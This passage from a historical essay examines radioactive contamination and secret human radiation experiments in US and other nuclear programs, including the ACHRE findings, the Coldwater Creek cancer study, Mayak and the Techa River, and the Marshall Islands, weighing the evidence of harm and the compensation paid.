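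Cotter was left with 8,900 tons of worthless barium sulfate. Burying it on site would have cost about $150,000, and sending it to a licensed site in New York about $2 million. Cotter repeatedly asked to use a government quarry at Weldon Spring, but the AEC refused because the U.S. Geological Survey had warned that the waste could reach the Missouri River just above the area's drinking water intakes. In 1973 Cotter mixed the waste with tens of thousands of tons of soil and dumped it illegally in West Lake, a public landfill that charged nothing.

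The AEC found out within months. Its staff thought Cotter had clearly broken the law, but that the soil had diluted the waste enough to make it harmless in theory. A draft letter required Cotter to study the health and environmental effects and propose solutions. The final version omitted that requirement, and in 1974 the agency ended Cotter's license without immediate sanctions.

The diluted waste contains thorium, which slowly decays into radium, and a 1982 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculated that radium activity would rise ninefold over 200 years. A 1977 helicopter survey had placed the waste in two parts of the landfill, and officials relied on that finding for more than 40 years. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged that the waste was spread throughout the site, though it still considers the risk to people outside the site low. Lee Sobotka, a Washington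 University chemist who has studied the site, told The Missouri Independent that the waste is dilute enough to count as low-level, but that government agencies will have to look after it forever. The cleanup of Coldwater Creek is expected to last until 2038, according to the Associated Press.

### Cancer and distance from the creek

In the 1950s and 1960s, St. Louis families donated their children's baby teeth to a survey of fallout. The survey recorded where each child lived, decades before Coldwater Creek became notorious. For *Cancer Incidence and Childhood Residence Near the Coldwater Creek Radioactive Waste Site*, Leung, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced some of the donors and asked them about their health. They compared 4,209 people, whose average age was 63, by how far from the creek they had lived as children.

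| Childhood distance from the creek | People reporting cancer | Odds ratio for any cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km or less | 39 of 130 (30%) | 1.44 (0.96 to 2.14) |
| Over 1 to 5 km | 164 of 583 (28%) | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.59) |
| Over 20 km | 311 of 1,303 (24%) | comparison group |

An odds ratio compares the odds of having had cancer in two groups. The ratios here are adjusted for sex, race, age and family background. For cancers that the team classed as sensitive to radiation in childhood (breast, thyroid, leukemia and basal cell skin cancer), the ratio in the nearest group was 1.85, with an interval of 1.21 to 2.81. The risk fell steadily with distance from the creek, as one would expect if the creek was the cause.

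The nearest group had only 130 people, however. About 31 of them would have had cancer at the most distant group's rate, so the raw excess is eight people. The result for any cancer was not statistically significant in that group. The summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health leaves this out and describes the odds ratio as a "44% higher risk", although the paper estimates the increase in risk at 29 percent. The result also depends on which cancers are counted. When radiation-sensitive cancers were defined using Nuclear Regulatory Commission findings, they were no more strongly linked to the creek than other cancers were. Leaving out prostate, thyroid and skin cancers, which doctors find more often when they look harder, weakened the link and left only 11 cases in the nearest group.

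The participants reported their own cancers, and their doses are unknown. People who had died could not take part. Recruitment ran from 2021 to 2024, after years of publicity about the creek. The team found that people from within 20 km were less likely to join, but those with cancer may still have been especially keen to.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. The team estimated about 700 extra cancers per 10,000 people in the nearest group. On the National Research Council's figure of 0.1 cancers per sievert:

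0.07 ÷ 0.1 = 0.7 Sv

That equals about 80 years at the highest dose rate calculated for the airport site in 1976. Children are more sensitive than adults, and the Council's figure leaves out basal cell cancers, but these differences probably do not account for the gap. A federal health agency that tried to reconstruct the doses had concluded that the risk was low. Leung and colleagues reply that the agency had no measurements from before the mid-1980s and may have underestimated what children took in. They also note that a state study which found no radiation pattern looked at people living in the area from 1996 to 2011, many of whom had not grown up there. These objections are fair, and the creek may well have caused some cancers, but probably far fewer than 700 per 10,000. Although the number is still uncertain, Congress passed a law in 2025 that compensates some people who lived near the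 waste, as Roll Call's *Reconciliation law offers radiation compensation to more people* explains.

### What the contractors stood to lose

A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to spend money preventing it. Government indemnity removed much of that reason at Rocky Flats, because Dow and Rockwell could let plutonium leave the site without expecting to pay the neighbors. Secrecy weakened the incentive further, because people rarely sue over contamination they have not heard of. The landowners filed their suit 33 years after the first big fire. Cotter had no indemnity and still bears part of the landfill's cleanup costs, but in 1973 dumping the waste cost almost nothing, while the cheapest lawful option cost $150,000.

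The contractors also have a reasonable case. The government owned Rocky Flats, set its production targets and decided what the public could know. Rockwell sued the Energy Department in 1989, arguing that it could not keep the plant running without breaking waste laws, because it had nowhere to lawfully send some of the waste. Without indemnity, few companies would have taken the work, and those that did would have charged far more. Taxpayers would still have paid if the government had run the plants itself, and the AEC's own record on disclosure was no better. Indemnity also protects the neighbors, because the Treasury can pay claims that a bankrupt company could not.

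The government can guarantee payment to the victims and still charge a careless contractor for part of the damage. Congress moved partway toward this in 1988, when Rocky Flats had been making pits for more than 35 years. It kept the indemnity but let the Energy Department fine contractors for breaking nuclear safety rules.

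## Experiments on patients, prisoners and soldiers

Doctors deliberately exposed people to radiation in hospitals, schools and prisons. The US federal government sponsored nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people from 1944 to 1974, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report*. Most used tracers, tiny amounts of radioactive material that let doctors follow a substance through the body, and probably harmed nobody. The most notorious experiments began as an attempt to protect bomb workers.

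### Why doctors injected plutonium

In August 1944 Don Mastick, a 23-year-old chemist at Los Alamos, was working with the laboratory's entire supply of plutonium, 10 milligrams, when the glass vial burst and sprayed some of it into his mouth. Louis Hempelmann, the health director, pumped his stomach and told him to recover the plutonium from what came up. Hempelmann could not tell how much was still inside Mastick. Plutonium settles in bone, as radium does, and many workers who had swallowed radium by licking their brushes while painting watch dials had developed a disease of the jawbone or, in some cases, bone cancer.

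Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory, approved research on detecting plutonium in the body but wanted any experiments on people done elsewhere. The matter became urgent in March 1945, when urine samples suggested that some workers might be carrying more than a microgram (a millionth of a gram) of plutonium. That estimate relied on animal data, and nobody knew whether people excreted plutonium at the same rate.

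The doctors decided to inject patients with a known amount and measure how much came out each day. That would give them the fraction of the plutonium that a person excretes daily, and they could then work backwards for a worker:

plutonium in the body = plutonium excreted in a day ÷ fraction excreted per day

Suppose the patients were passing 0.01 percent of their plutonium a day. A worker who passed 0.0001 micrograms a day would then have about 1 microgram inside:

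0.0001 ÷ 0.0001 = 1 microgram

The real fraction falls with time, so Wright Langham, a Los Alamos biochemist, later built a model from the early results, samples collected from two of the patients in 1950, and data from workers. Plants have used versions of this model ever since, and ACHRE reported that radiation scientists generally agreed the experiments were useful.

Officials used experience with radium and animal experiments, not the injections, to set the limit on plutonium in workers' bodies. The limit was first 5 micrograms, then 1 microgram from 1945. In September 1949 American, British and Canadian experts recommended 0.1 micrograms. Langham protested in January 1950 that this was unnecessarily low, might cut the "efficiency and productivity" of Los Alamos, and could add millions of dollars to building costs. Four days later he and four other scientists met in Washington. They kept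 no minutes, and Shields Warren, the head of the AEC's medical division, settled on 0.5 micrograms. The decision looks like a bargain between safety and production, although Langham also had scientific objections and the limit was still in use 45 years later.

### The eighteen patients

Between 1945 and 1947 doctors injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium. ACHRE pieced together what the patients had heard about it from medical records, letters and interviews:

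| Hospital | Patients | What doctors apparently told them |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | 1 | Nothing that amounted to asking for consent |
| University of Rochester | 11 | Nothing about an experiment |
| University of Chicago | 3 | That the substance was "not necessarily" for their benefit but might help others |
| University of California | 3 | In some cases perhaps nothing, in others that it resembled substances used to control growth |

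The Oak Ridge patient was Ebb Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties. According to the Nuclear Museum, Joseph Howland, an army doctor, told AEC investigators in 1974 that he had given Cade the injection. One of the California patients was a boy with bone cancer whose family had brought him from Australia for treatment.

The doctors expected no immediate illness from such small amounts, and apparently none occurred. They knew that plutonium might cause cancer ten or twenty years later, so they tried to choose people who would die of something else first. At Chicago, where the doses were highest, all three patients seemed to be dying. Elsewhere the doctors chose less carefully. One woman at Rochester had symptoms of malnutrition that apparently cleared up with food and rest. Seven of the eighteen patients lived more than ten years and five more than twenty, according to the House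 Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986). One Rochester patient lived until 1984.

ACHRE could not determine whether the plutonium had injured any of the patients. It still judged the experiments unethical, because the doctors had used people who trusted them and would gain nothing from the injections. The defense is that the country was at war, the risk was small, and doctors of that period often experimented on patients without asking. Even the word "plutonium" was secret, but a doctor could have explained that the injection was an experiment without naming the substance. Finding willing subjects also seems to have been possible. In a related study at Rochester, five patients reportedly volunteered to receive polonium after hearing about "the general problem", and members of the public later wrote to the AEC volunteering for research. One of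 ACHRE's fourteen members did not accept its reading of the evidence on consent.

The uranium injections are harder to defend. In 1946 and 1947 doctors at Rochester injected six patients with uranium to find the lowest dose that would damage the kidneys, and reported slight damage in the sixth. One patient was a homeless man who, according to the doctors' notes, "agreed willingly" to enter the unit because he had nowhere to live. From 1953 to 1957 Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston injected eleven dying patients with uranium, at doses similar to or higher than the one that had caused damage at Rochester. Most had brain cancer, which the doctors hoped eventually to treat with uranium, but these injections had no prospect of helping them. One of the Boston patients had arrived unconscious after an injury, and the hospital never learned who he was.

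### "A devastating lawsuit"

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, recommended declassifying a report on two of the Chicago patients. He thought publishing it would not break any secrecy rules. The AEC took over the program on January 1, and on February 28 one of its declassification officers disagreed. The officer thought the patients had probably consented but noted that the report did not mention consent. He wrote that without the right documents, the doctors and the government were open to "a devastating lawsuit", and that the report's "coldly scientific manner" would make a bad impression on the public. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* also cites a March memo in which the AEC's medical chief gave the legal problem as the main reason for withholding the report.

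On April 17, 1947, Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC made this a general policy by ordering officials to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". ACHRE found the memo in 1994. *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) reported it along with other documents that contradicted the usual claim that secrecy had only protected national security.

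That same April, Carroll Wilson, the AEC's general manager, sent a letter setting out rules for future experiments. There had to be some hope that the treatment would help the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. In November he asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing". These were strict rules for the time. Doctors had given seventeen of the eighteen plutonium injections before the April letter, and none of the seventeen met the new rules. The AEC would declassify only experiments that complied, so the reports on the patients had to stay secret. It did not want to explain to the patients why it had changed the rules.

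Elmer Allen, in California, was the only patient injected after the April letter. Of the sixteen patients' charts that investigators could find in 1974, only his had any evidence of consent. Two doctors attested that they had explained the procedure and that he had agreed. But the AEC later told his own doctor that it wanted to follow up on his "treatment", so Allen probably never learned that the injection had no chance of helping him.

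Few people outside the AEC's projects seem to have heard of the consent rules. The agency supplied radioisotopes to hospitals nationwide, but ACHRE found no sign that it told the doctors who applied for them about the rules. Public relations and insurance staff, however, were still reading medical papers before release in 1949. According to a document cited by ACHRE, the insurance staff worried that one paper might arouse "some claim consciousness on the part of former employees".

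The directors of two divisions at Argonne, the AEC's laboratory near Chicago, thought that releasing the reports would not harm national interests. The AEC replied in the summer of 1947 that the injections had not been for treatment. An official at the time might still have sincerely believed that a scandal would damage the bomb program and therefore the country. The secrecy was incomplete. Langham mentioned fifteen subjects at an open conference in 1956, though nothing he said would have told patients that they were among them.

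In 1973 researchers with AEC funding set out to examine three survivors and exhume at least one of the dead. Officials told Allen's doctor and the families of the dead that the work was connected with past medical treatment. The AEC's own investigators found in 1974 that the researchers had deceived the survivors. According to a letter quoted by ACHRE, Hempelmann had already suggested in 1955 that researchers pose as life insurance agents to examine former AEC workers, and remarked that it was harder to find an excuse for examining workers than former hospital patients.

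### Cancer patients in Cincinnati

The military also wanted to know how a large dose of radiation to the whole body would affect soldiers. At the University of Cincinnati, doctors gave such doses to cancer patients. *Radiation Effects in Man* (Saenger, Silberstein and colleagues, 1971), a progress report for the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency, covers the effects on the patients' blood, immune systems and minds.

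The doctors presented the whole-body radiation as cancer treatment, which makes this case harder to judge than the plutonium injections. Such radiation was an accepted treatment for some cancers that spread through the blood, but its value against radiation-resistant solid tumors was much less clear. ACHRE left it to a court or a review panel to decide whether doctors at the time considered the treatment controversial for such tumors but did not tell the patients, and whether the treatment had injured them.

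According to *Coming Clean After Decades of Dirty Science*, a Los Angeles Times editorial on the draft report, poor patients received ten times the dose considered safe, and several died as a result. The comparison with a safe dose means little, because most radiation treatment for cancer exceeds what would be safe for a healthy person. It is more useful to compare the patients' treatment with what they would have received if the Pentagon had not wanted the data. Whole-body radiation suppresses the bone marrow and could kill a weak patient within weeks, but so could advanced cancer, which made it hard to say how many deaths the radiation caused.

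### Prisoners in Oregon and Washington

From 1963 to 1971, researchers X-rayed the testes of 67 prisoners in Oregon and 64 in Washington to learn how radiation affects fertility. The AEC paid for the work, partly because the military wanted to know the risks to soldiers and astronauts. C. Alvin Paulsen ran the Washington study, and Carl Heller, his former professor, soon got funding for the Oregon study. Prisoners were convenient subjects because, as Paulsen told High Country News, "They were a population that wasn't going anywhere." He added that he had known nothing about radiation at the time.

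Prisoners in Oregon usually earned 25 cents a day, according to EBSCO. Heller offered them a small payment for taking part and a bonus for each biopsy, in which doctors removed a piece of tissue from the testes. The men also had to agree to a vasectomy at the end, in case the radiation had damaged their sperm. ACHRE noted that payments could total more than $100, or 400 days' prison wages. That much money might lead a man to accept a risk he would otherwise refuse.

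Most researchers of the 1960s saw nothing wrong with using prisoners, and ACHRE did not condemn the studies for that alone. It compared them with standards that prison researchers and prison officials had agreed on at a conference in Boston in 1962. Prisoners should be told about every possible harm, and rewards should not be so large that consent means little. The studies fell short of the standards of their time because some of the men in both states heard nothing about the small risk of testicular cancer, or heard about it only after they had joined.

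The government planned to check the men's health afterward, but dropped the plan in 1976 at the request of the U.S. Attorney in Portland, because some of the men were suing. Each man in the Oregon suit received $2,000, according to Seattle Weekly. The Washington case was settled much later, for $2.4 million (*Washington Radiation Suit Settled for $2.4 Million*, Prison Legal News, 2000).

### The Fernald School

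At the Fernald School, a Massachusetts institution for children whom the state called mentally retarded, scientists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) put traces of radioactive iron and calcium in boys' breakfasts. They wanted to know how the body absorbs the two minerals. The National Institutes of Health, the AEC and the Quaker Oats Company paid for the research, according to ACHRE. The Harvard Crimson's *A History of Human Guinea Pigs* lists 17 pupils in the iron study in 1946 and 54 in the calcium study of 1950 to 1953. The researchers recruited boys into a "Science Club" by promising "special privileges", Priceonomics reports.

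The amounts were tiny and probably did no harm, but ACHRE concluded that the researchers had wronged the boys, who lived in an institution and had little power to refuse. In some riskier tracer studies, doctors gave children radioactive iodine at doses that increased their chance of thyroid cancer by an amount ACHRE said would be unacceptable today.

### Troops at the bomb tests

More than 200,000 members of the armed forces took part in atomic tests, mostly for training or to help run the tests. In Nevada, soldiers crouched in trenches a few miles from an explosion and then advanced toward the blast area. The army wanted to teach them how to fight on an atomic battlefield and to see whether they would keep following orders.

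ACHRE did not consider the maneuvers human experiments, since their purpose was training. A small number of soldiers were research subjects, in studies of their behavior for example, but they generally faced no greater risk than the others. None of these studies aimed to measure the effects of radiation on the body. Whether a soldier was a research subject made no difference to his dose, but it did affect his rights. In a secret 1953 memo, the Secretary of Defense required voluntary consent for military experiments, a rule modeled on the Nuremberg Code that followed the trial of Nazi doctors. ACHRE found little evidence that the memo reached the people running experiments at the tests. Soldiers on maneuvers had no right to refuse in any case, because they were under orders.

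The best-known evidence of illness comes from Smoky, a nuclear test in Nevada on August 31, 1957. The federal Centers for Disease Control began investigating after a former soldier who had been there developed leukemia. In 1980 Glyn Caldwell and colleagues reported nine cases of leukemia among 3,224 participants, compared with an expected 3.5. Chance alone would produce nine or more cases about 1 percent of the time. Leaving out the soldier who prompted the study reduces the count to eight, and chance would still produce eight or more cases only about 3 percent of the time.

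The men's recorded doses do not explain the excess. Their film badges, which measured radiation from outside the body, averaged a little under 5 mSv. On the National Research Council's figure of 0.1 cancers per sievert:

3,224 × 0.005 × 0.1 = about 1.6 extra cancers of all kinds

Only a minority of those would be leukemias. The badges may have missed radioactive dust that the men inhaled, but that dust would mostly irradiate the lungs and bones, and a later count found no increase in cancer overall. Smoky was also one of many tests, and investigators studied it because they already knew of a case. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine compared about 70,000 participants in five test series with similar men who had not taken part. Leukemia deaths were 14 percent higher among the participants, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiation may well have caused some leukemias, but the Smoky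 result alone is weak evidence for a large number.

Soldiers at the tests had sworn not to discuss what they saw. Some kept the secret even from their doctors and families, and the oath made it harder for them to find each other or support a claim. Congress released them from it in 1996, but many of the records they needed were missing by then or had never existed. In 1947, advisers had proposed a confidential program for veterans' claims. The government could not tell ACHRE whether officials had ever kept secret files on such claims, which the committee called "very troubling". A separate legal rule kept soldiers from suing over injuries they suffered in service.

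### How the story came out

In 1984 Richard Ottinger, a congressman from New York, asked the Energy Department for a list of its experiments on people. Edward Markey, his successor as subcommittee chairman, published a staff report in 1986 that described 31 experiments on about 695 people. The staff recommended that the department find the subjects, follow their health and compensate them. The report covered the plutonium injections but did not name the patients, and it had little effect.

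Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, spent six years finding out who they were, according to Democracy Now!'s *Plutonium Files*. Her articles appeared in November 1993. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary had already started reviewing the department's old secrets, and an aide had warned her that the articles were coming. O'Leary added human experiments to the list of subjects to make public, and in January 1994 Clinton appointed ACHRE. Two former members of the Fernald Science Club testified before the U.S. Senate (1994) that month.

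Some people thought the public reaction was exaggerated because doctors had published many of the experiments in medical journals and the government had already investigated some of them, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments acknowledged. That objection applies to most of the 4,000 experiments. But Welsome had identified patients previously known only by case numbers and written about their families, and the documents explaining why the Atomic Energy Commission had hidden the plutonium injections were still secret.

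### How ACHRE judged the past

ACHRE had thirteen experts in fields such as medicine, law, history and ethics, and one representative of the public. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired it. The members held sixteen public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses and reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents. For most experiments they found only fragmentary records, without names or doses, so they studied eight groups of cases in detail. These included deliberate releases such as the Green Run, and the government's study of uranium miners whom it had not warned.

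The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) judged each case by three standards: basic moral principles, the government's own policies at the time, and the professional ethics that doctors then accepted. The last two help answer the objection that it is unfair to judge people in the 1940s by modern rules. The Atomic Energy Commission, for example, had described what it considered proper consent in 1947, so ACHRE could judge it by its own standard. The committee blamed officials and doctors most for experiments that could not have helped the subject, and less where there was some reason to hope for a benefit.

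According to the American Institute of Physics report *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), ACHRE also concluded that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and dishonesty that followed. This is plausible for the tracer studies and the secret releases, since the doses were mostly small and the distrust lasted for decades. It would be wrong to extend the conclusion to the uranium miners, several hundred of whom had died, according to the committee. Many records are also missing, which makes it hard to be confident about the injuries.

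ACHRE's members found it hardest to agree on remedies. They recommended a personal apology and payment for two groups. The first was people who had lost the chance to seek justice because officials hid an experiment to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit. The second was people physically injured by an experiment that offered them no prospect of benefit, or by a controversial treatment that doctors had presented as standard. People whom researchers had used without consent but had not injured would get only an apology. ACHRE named the Fernald boys as the clearest example of this last group.

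A plutonium patient's family could therefore receive money without showing injury, while a Fernald boy could not. ACHRE reasoned that the cover-up had taken away the patients' chance to sue during their lifetimes. The distinction makes sense, but it depends on which documents survived. Without the 1947 memos, the plutonium families would have had a much weaker case.

### The apology and the payments

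Clinton accepted the report at the White House on October 3, 1995, and apologized to the subjects, their families and their communities. He said the government had a duty to tell the truth and that "Our government failed in that duty". According to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*, the administration decided that this speech was enough of an apology for most subjects and that it would not investigate each case to decide who deserved a personal one.

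By early 1997 the government had settled with 16 families of the plutonium patients. ACHRE had also recommended paying 52 other people (a patient injected with zirconium and the subjects of wartime whole-body radiation experiments), but nobody could identify them. So the families of fewer than a quarter of the 70 people for whom ACHRE definitely recommended payment had received any money. Other subjects had to file claims and show that they had been injured.

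Many of the people affected thought ACHRE had been too lenient. At a workshop in February 1996, some objected to its advice on notification. The committee had recommended contacting subjects for health reasons only if the experiment had raised their remaining risk of fatal cancer by at least 1 in 1,000 and their risk in a particular organ by more than 10 percent, and if early detection would help. It found nobody in the experiments it reviewed who met these conditions. It argued that a letter could frighten people and lead to useless tests. The critics replied that people the government had wronged were entitled to know, whether or not a doctor could help them, and that the government should not be the one to decide.

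The critics had the better argument about the right to know, and the administration partly conceded it by promising to inform identified subjects who asked, though people who don't know they were in an experiment are unlikely to ask. The critics also had reason to object to requiring proof of injury, because the doctors and agencies that should have kept the records often had not. ACHRE's best defense is that it had eighteen months to cover thousands of experiments and could not examine every patient's file.

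ACHRE gave "a qualified yes" when asked whether such abuses could happen again, because agencies could still do secret research on people and sometimes waive the requirement for their consent. In 1997, Clinton responded by directing agencies to propose rules ending the waiver, according to the Department of Energy. The government also put hundreds of thousands of pages about the experiments on the internet, but took many of them down after the attacks of September 2001.

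## The Soviet Union, Britain and France compared

The United States was secretive, democratic, in a hurry and, for a while, ahead, so its record alone cannot show which of these conditions led it to injure its citizens. Other nuclear states combined them differently. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship hurrying to catch up, while Britain and France were democracies with no hope of overtaking either superpower. No country built nuclear weapons openly, so the comparison cannot show how people living near a nuclear program would have been treated without secrecy.

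### Mayak and the Techa River

Mayak, in the southern Urals, made plutonium much as Hanford did and produced the same kind of acid waste. Hanford put most of its waste in tanks. From 1949 Mayak poured a large part of its waste into the Techa, a small river that supplied drinking water to the villages along it. Shishkina, Napier and colleagues (2023), in *Dose estimates and their uncertainties for use in epidemiological studies*, put the total at about 10¹⁷ decays per second:

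10¹⁷ ÷ (3.7 × 10¹⁰) = about 2.7 million curies

That is nearly four times the amount of iodine that Hanford released, and it included long-lived strontium-90. More than 30,000 people lived in the riverside villages between 1950 and 1961. In Metlino, 7 kilometers downstream, officials banned the use of river water in August 1951 and moved everyone out in 1956. The other villages got wells in 1953 and 1954, after their residents had swallowed most of the strontium they would ever take in. Officials did not relocate Muslyumovo, 78 kilometers downstream.

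Strontium settles in bone, so the marrow received far more radiation than other organs. People exposed to the river or to a later explosion at the plant received an average of about 21 rad to the marrow and 3 rad to the stomach.

Preston (2024), in *Mortality and Cancer Incidence in the Techa River and 1957 Accident Cohorts*, reports on 47,950 of these people, 3,783 of whom had died of solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 6 percent for every 10 rad, with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 11 percent. The average dose was 3.7 rad, which gives a rough estimate of the extra deaths:

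0.06 × 3.7 ÷ 10 = 0.022

3,783 × 0.022 ÷ 1.022 = about 80

The interval runs from about 25 to 145, not counting leukemia. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* cites an analysis that attributed 40 percent of 50 leukemia deaths, or about 20, to radiation. The true toll is probably higher, because a third of the people in the combined study had moved away or could not be traced.

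This is fewer deaths than Mayak's reputation suggests. American uranium mining caused about 335 extra lung cancer deaths in a study group less than a tenth the size. The Soviet Union therefore did not do worse than the United States in every case, although it treated the people beside its plutonium plant far worse.

The Techa results are also relevant to the argument about slow doses. The villagers received their radiation over years, yet their risk per rad was roughly the same as that of the atomic bomb survivors. *Solid Cancer Incidence in the Techa River Incidence Cohort* (2015), an earlier count of new cancers among 17,435 people, found a similar risk per rad, but it is not independent confirmation because it covered many of the same people. In both studies, the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero.

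Mayak's workers fared worse than the villagers. In the plant's first years, average doses in some departments reached about 1 Sv a year, twenty times the current American limit. Georgetown Lombardi's *Rate of Rare Liver Cancer High Among Russian Nuclear Workers* (2025) describes raised rates of liver and bile duct cancer among these workers decades later.

### The explosion of 1957

On September 29, 1957, after the cooling failed in one of Mayak's waste tanks, the contents dried out and exploded. About 2 million curies of radioactivity went into the air and came down in a long strip to the northeast. A local newspaper explained the glow in the sky as northern lights. Soldiers moved about 1,100 people within about ten days, but most of the roughly 10,000 who eventually had to leave lived on contaminated ground for eight months or more. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*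 reported that thirty villages vanished from Soviet maps. The government admitted the explosion only in June 1989.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile, described the 1957 Kyshtym nuclear accident in print in 1976. The following year, a citizens' group in Washington obtained CIA files on the accident through a freedom of information request and accused the agency of hiding it for nearly twenty years, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*. The historian Thomas Rabl argues in *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (2012) that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford.

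The evidence for the motive is good, at least for the later period. In October 1978 the CIA's outside advisers suggested publishing an account of the accident to correct exaggerated stories. In a CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), an official recommended against it because Americans were arguing intensely about nuclear power and radioactive waste, and the agency might "get caught in the middle". But the official also dismissed a massive explosion in a waste store as "a scientifically incredible event", which is hard to reconcile with Rabl's claim that the CIA had understood the accident for eighteen years. More likely, the agency knew that something serious had happened but was wrong about what it was. Scientists at Oak Ridge, working mostly from published Soviet studies of contaminated lakes and animals, came closer to the truth in 1979.

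The two governments had opposite interests in almost everything, but both preferred that the public not think about exploding waste tanks.

After 1991 the Urals became one of the best places in the world to study the effects of radiation received slowly. The US Department of Energy began paying for joint research in 1994 and stopped after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) notes that many of the results are still unpublished. A Russian law of 1993 gave benefits to people affected by the river's contamination and the explosion.

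### Semipalatinsk and Totskoye

The Soviet Union exploded its first nuclear bomb in August 1949 near Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, and held more than 450 tests there in total. The cloud from the first test passed over the village of Dolon, where nobody had warned the residents. In 1957 the authorities opened a clinic to monitor people in the area and disguised it as an anti-brucellosis dispensary, named after a livestock disease. Karl Herde had used a similar cover on the farms around Hanford in 1946.

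Researchers have found more cancer deaths in the exposed villages than elsewhere, but the number due to fallout is uncertain. *Radiation Exposure and Cancer Mortality in Populations* lists smoking, diet, water quality and work among other possible causes, and a delay of up to thirty years makes the causes harder to separate. Testing ended after gas leaked from an underground explosion in February 1989. The poet Olzhas Suleimenov called for protests on live television, and a mass movement formed within days. Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991 and passed a compensation law the next year, but inflation soon wiped out most of the payments' value.

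The Soviet army also marched soldiers toward a nuclear explosion. On September 14, 1954, a bomber dropped a 40-kiloton bomb near Totskoye, in Russia's Orenburg region, and about 45,000 troops then fought a mock battle around the blast area. The bomb burst about 350 meters up, high enough to limit local fallout. Like American soldiers, the men had to swear secrecy, and little reliable information survives about their doses or later health. The exercise had the same purpose as the American maneuvers in Nevada, but it was unusual because the nuclear test took place in a populated farming region.

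### Two plutonium cities

The historian Kate Brown compared Hanford and Mayak in *Plutopia* (2013), focusing on Richland and Ozersk, the cities that housed their staff. Both governments needed skilled people who would stay, keep secrets and handle plutonium, so they offered them good houses, schools and wages. In return, Brown argues, the residents accepted surveillance and official assurances about their safety, and came to think of themselves as fortunate. Other people did the dirtiest jobs or lived in the most dangerous places. In America these were construction crews and farmers downwind, and in the Urals they were prisoners, conscripts, and Tatar and Bashkir villagers. In her view, the needs of the plants shaped both cities more than capitalism or communism did.

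Some reviewers thought the book made the two places seem too similar and relied too much on residents' own accounts of illness. Brown also estimates that each plant released about 200 million curies, which she says is more than the Chernobyl accident released. But total curies are a poor measure of harm, and her total includes waste that never reached anyone.

The criticism that Brown overstates the likeness between Hanford and Mayak is strong. Hanford had already cut its iodine emissions drastically by 1949, the year Mayak began dumping in the Techa. Richland's residents could also quit and move away, whereas Ozersk was fenced and appeared on no map. Brown argues more convincingly that a government can win the trust of the people closest to a dangerous plant by paying them well, which probably does not depend much on the type of government.

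### Bravo and the Marshall Islands

The Western powers held their largest tests on land whose inhabitants had little or no say in the decision. The United States governed the Marshall Islands under a United Nations trusteeship and exploded 67 nuclear bombs there between 1946 and 1958. Their combined yield was about a hundred times that of all the open-air tests in Nevada.

On March 1, 1954, a hydrogen bomb called Bravo exploded with a force of 15 megatons, two and a half times what its designers expected. White ash fell on Rongelap atoll, and children played in it. The military removed 28 American weather staff from a neighboring atoll on March 2 and the 64 people on Rongelap on March 3. By then the Rongelap people had received a whole-body dose of well over 100 rad, which was enough to make many of them sick and exceeded the evacuation limit used at the Trinity test. American doctors followed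 their health for decades.

ACHRE found no evidence that anyone had exposed the islanders in order to study them. But in 1957 the AEC let them return to their still-contaminated island, and they left again in 1985. Merril Eisenbud, who had argued for protecting uranium miners, told an AEC advisory committee in 1956 that data on people living with such contamination would be valuable. He added that although the islanders did not live as "civilized people" did, they were "more like us than the mice".

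In 2010 scientists at the National Cancer Institute projected that fallout would cause about 170 cancers among Marshallese alive during the testing period, or 1.6 percent of all their cancers. For the 82 people on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae in 1954, who were under the worst of the fallout, the share was 55 percent. Because that is more than half, a member of this group with cancer, unlike one of the Utah plaintiffs, could have met the "more likely than not" test in an American court. But an agreement that took effect in 1986 closed those courts to the islanders in exchange for a $150 million fund. A special tribunal later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which remains unpaid.

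### Australia, Algeria and Polynesia

Britain exploded twelve bombs in Australia between 1952 and 1957 with the agreement of the Australian government, but not of the Aboriginal people who lived around the desert sites. Australia left Aboriginal people out of its official population count until 1967. A handful of patrol officers had to keep them out of an area the size of a large country. In May 1957 soldiers at Maralinga found a family of four camping beside a bomb crater. Smaller experiments, which continued until 1963, scattered about 22 kilograms of plutonium over the desert.

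An Australian royal commission investigated the British nuclear tests in 1984 and 1985 and embarrassed Britain into contributing £20 million to the cleanup. The Maralinga people received A$13.5 million in 1994. The victims in the Australian case fared relatively well because Australia's government answered to its own voters and had the power to demand documents from Britain.

France carried out 17 tests in the Algerian Sahara from 1960 to 1966, eleven of them after Algeria became independent. In May 1962 the underground test Béryl blew open its tunnel, and a radioactive cloud passed over soldiers, local people and two French ministers who had come to watch. France then moved to Polynesia and carried out 193 tests there by 1996. More than 40 were in the open air, all after the superpowers had agreed to test only underground.

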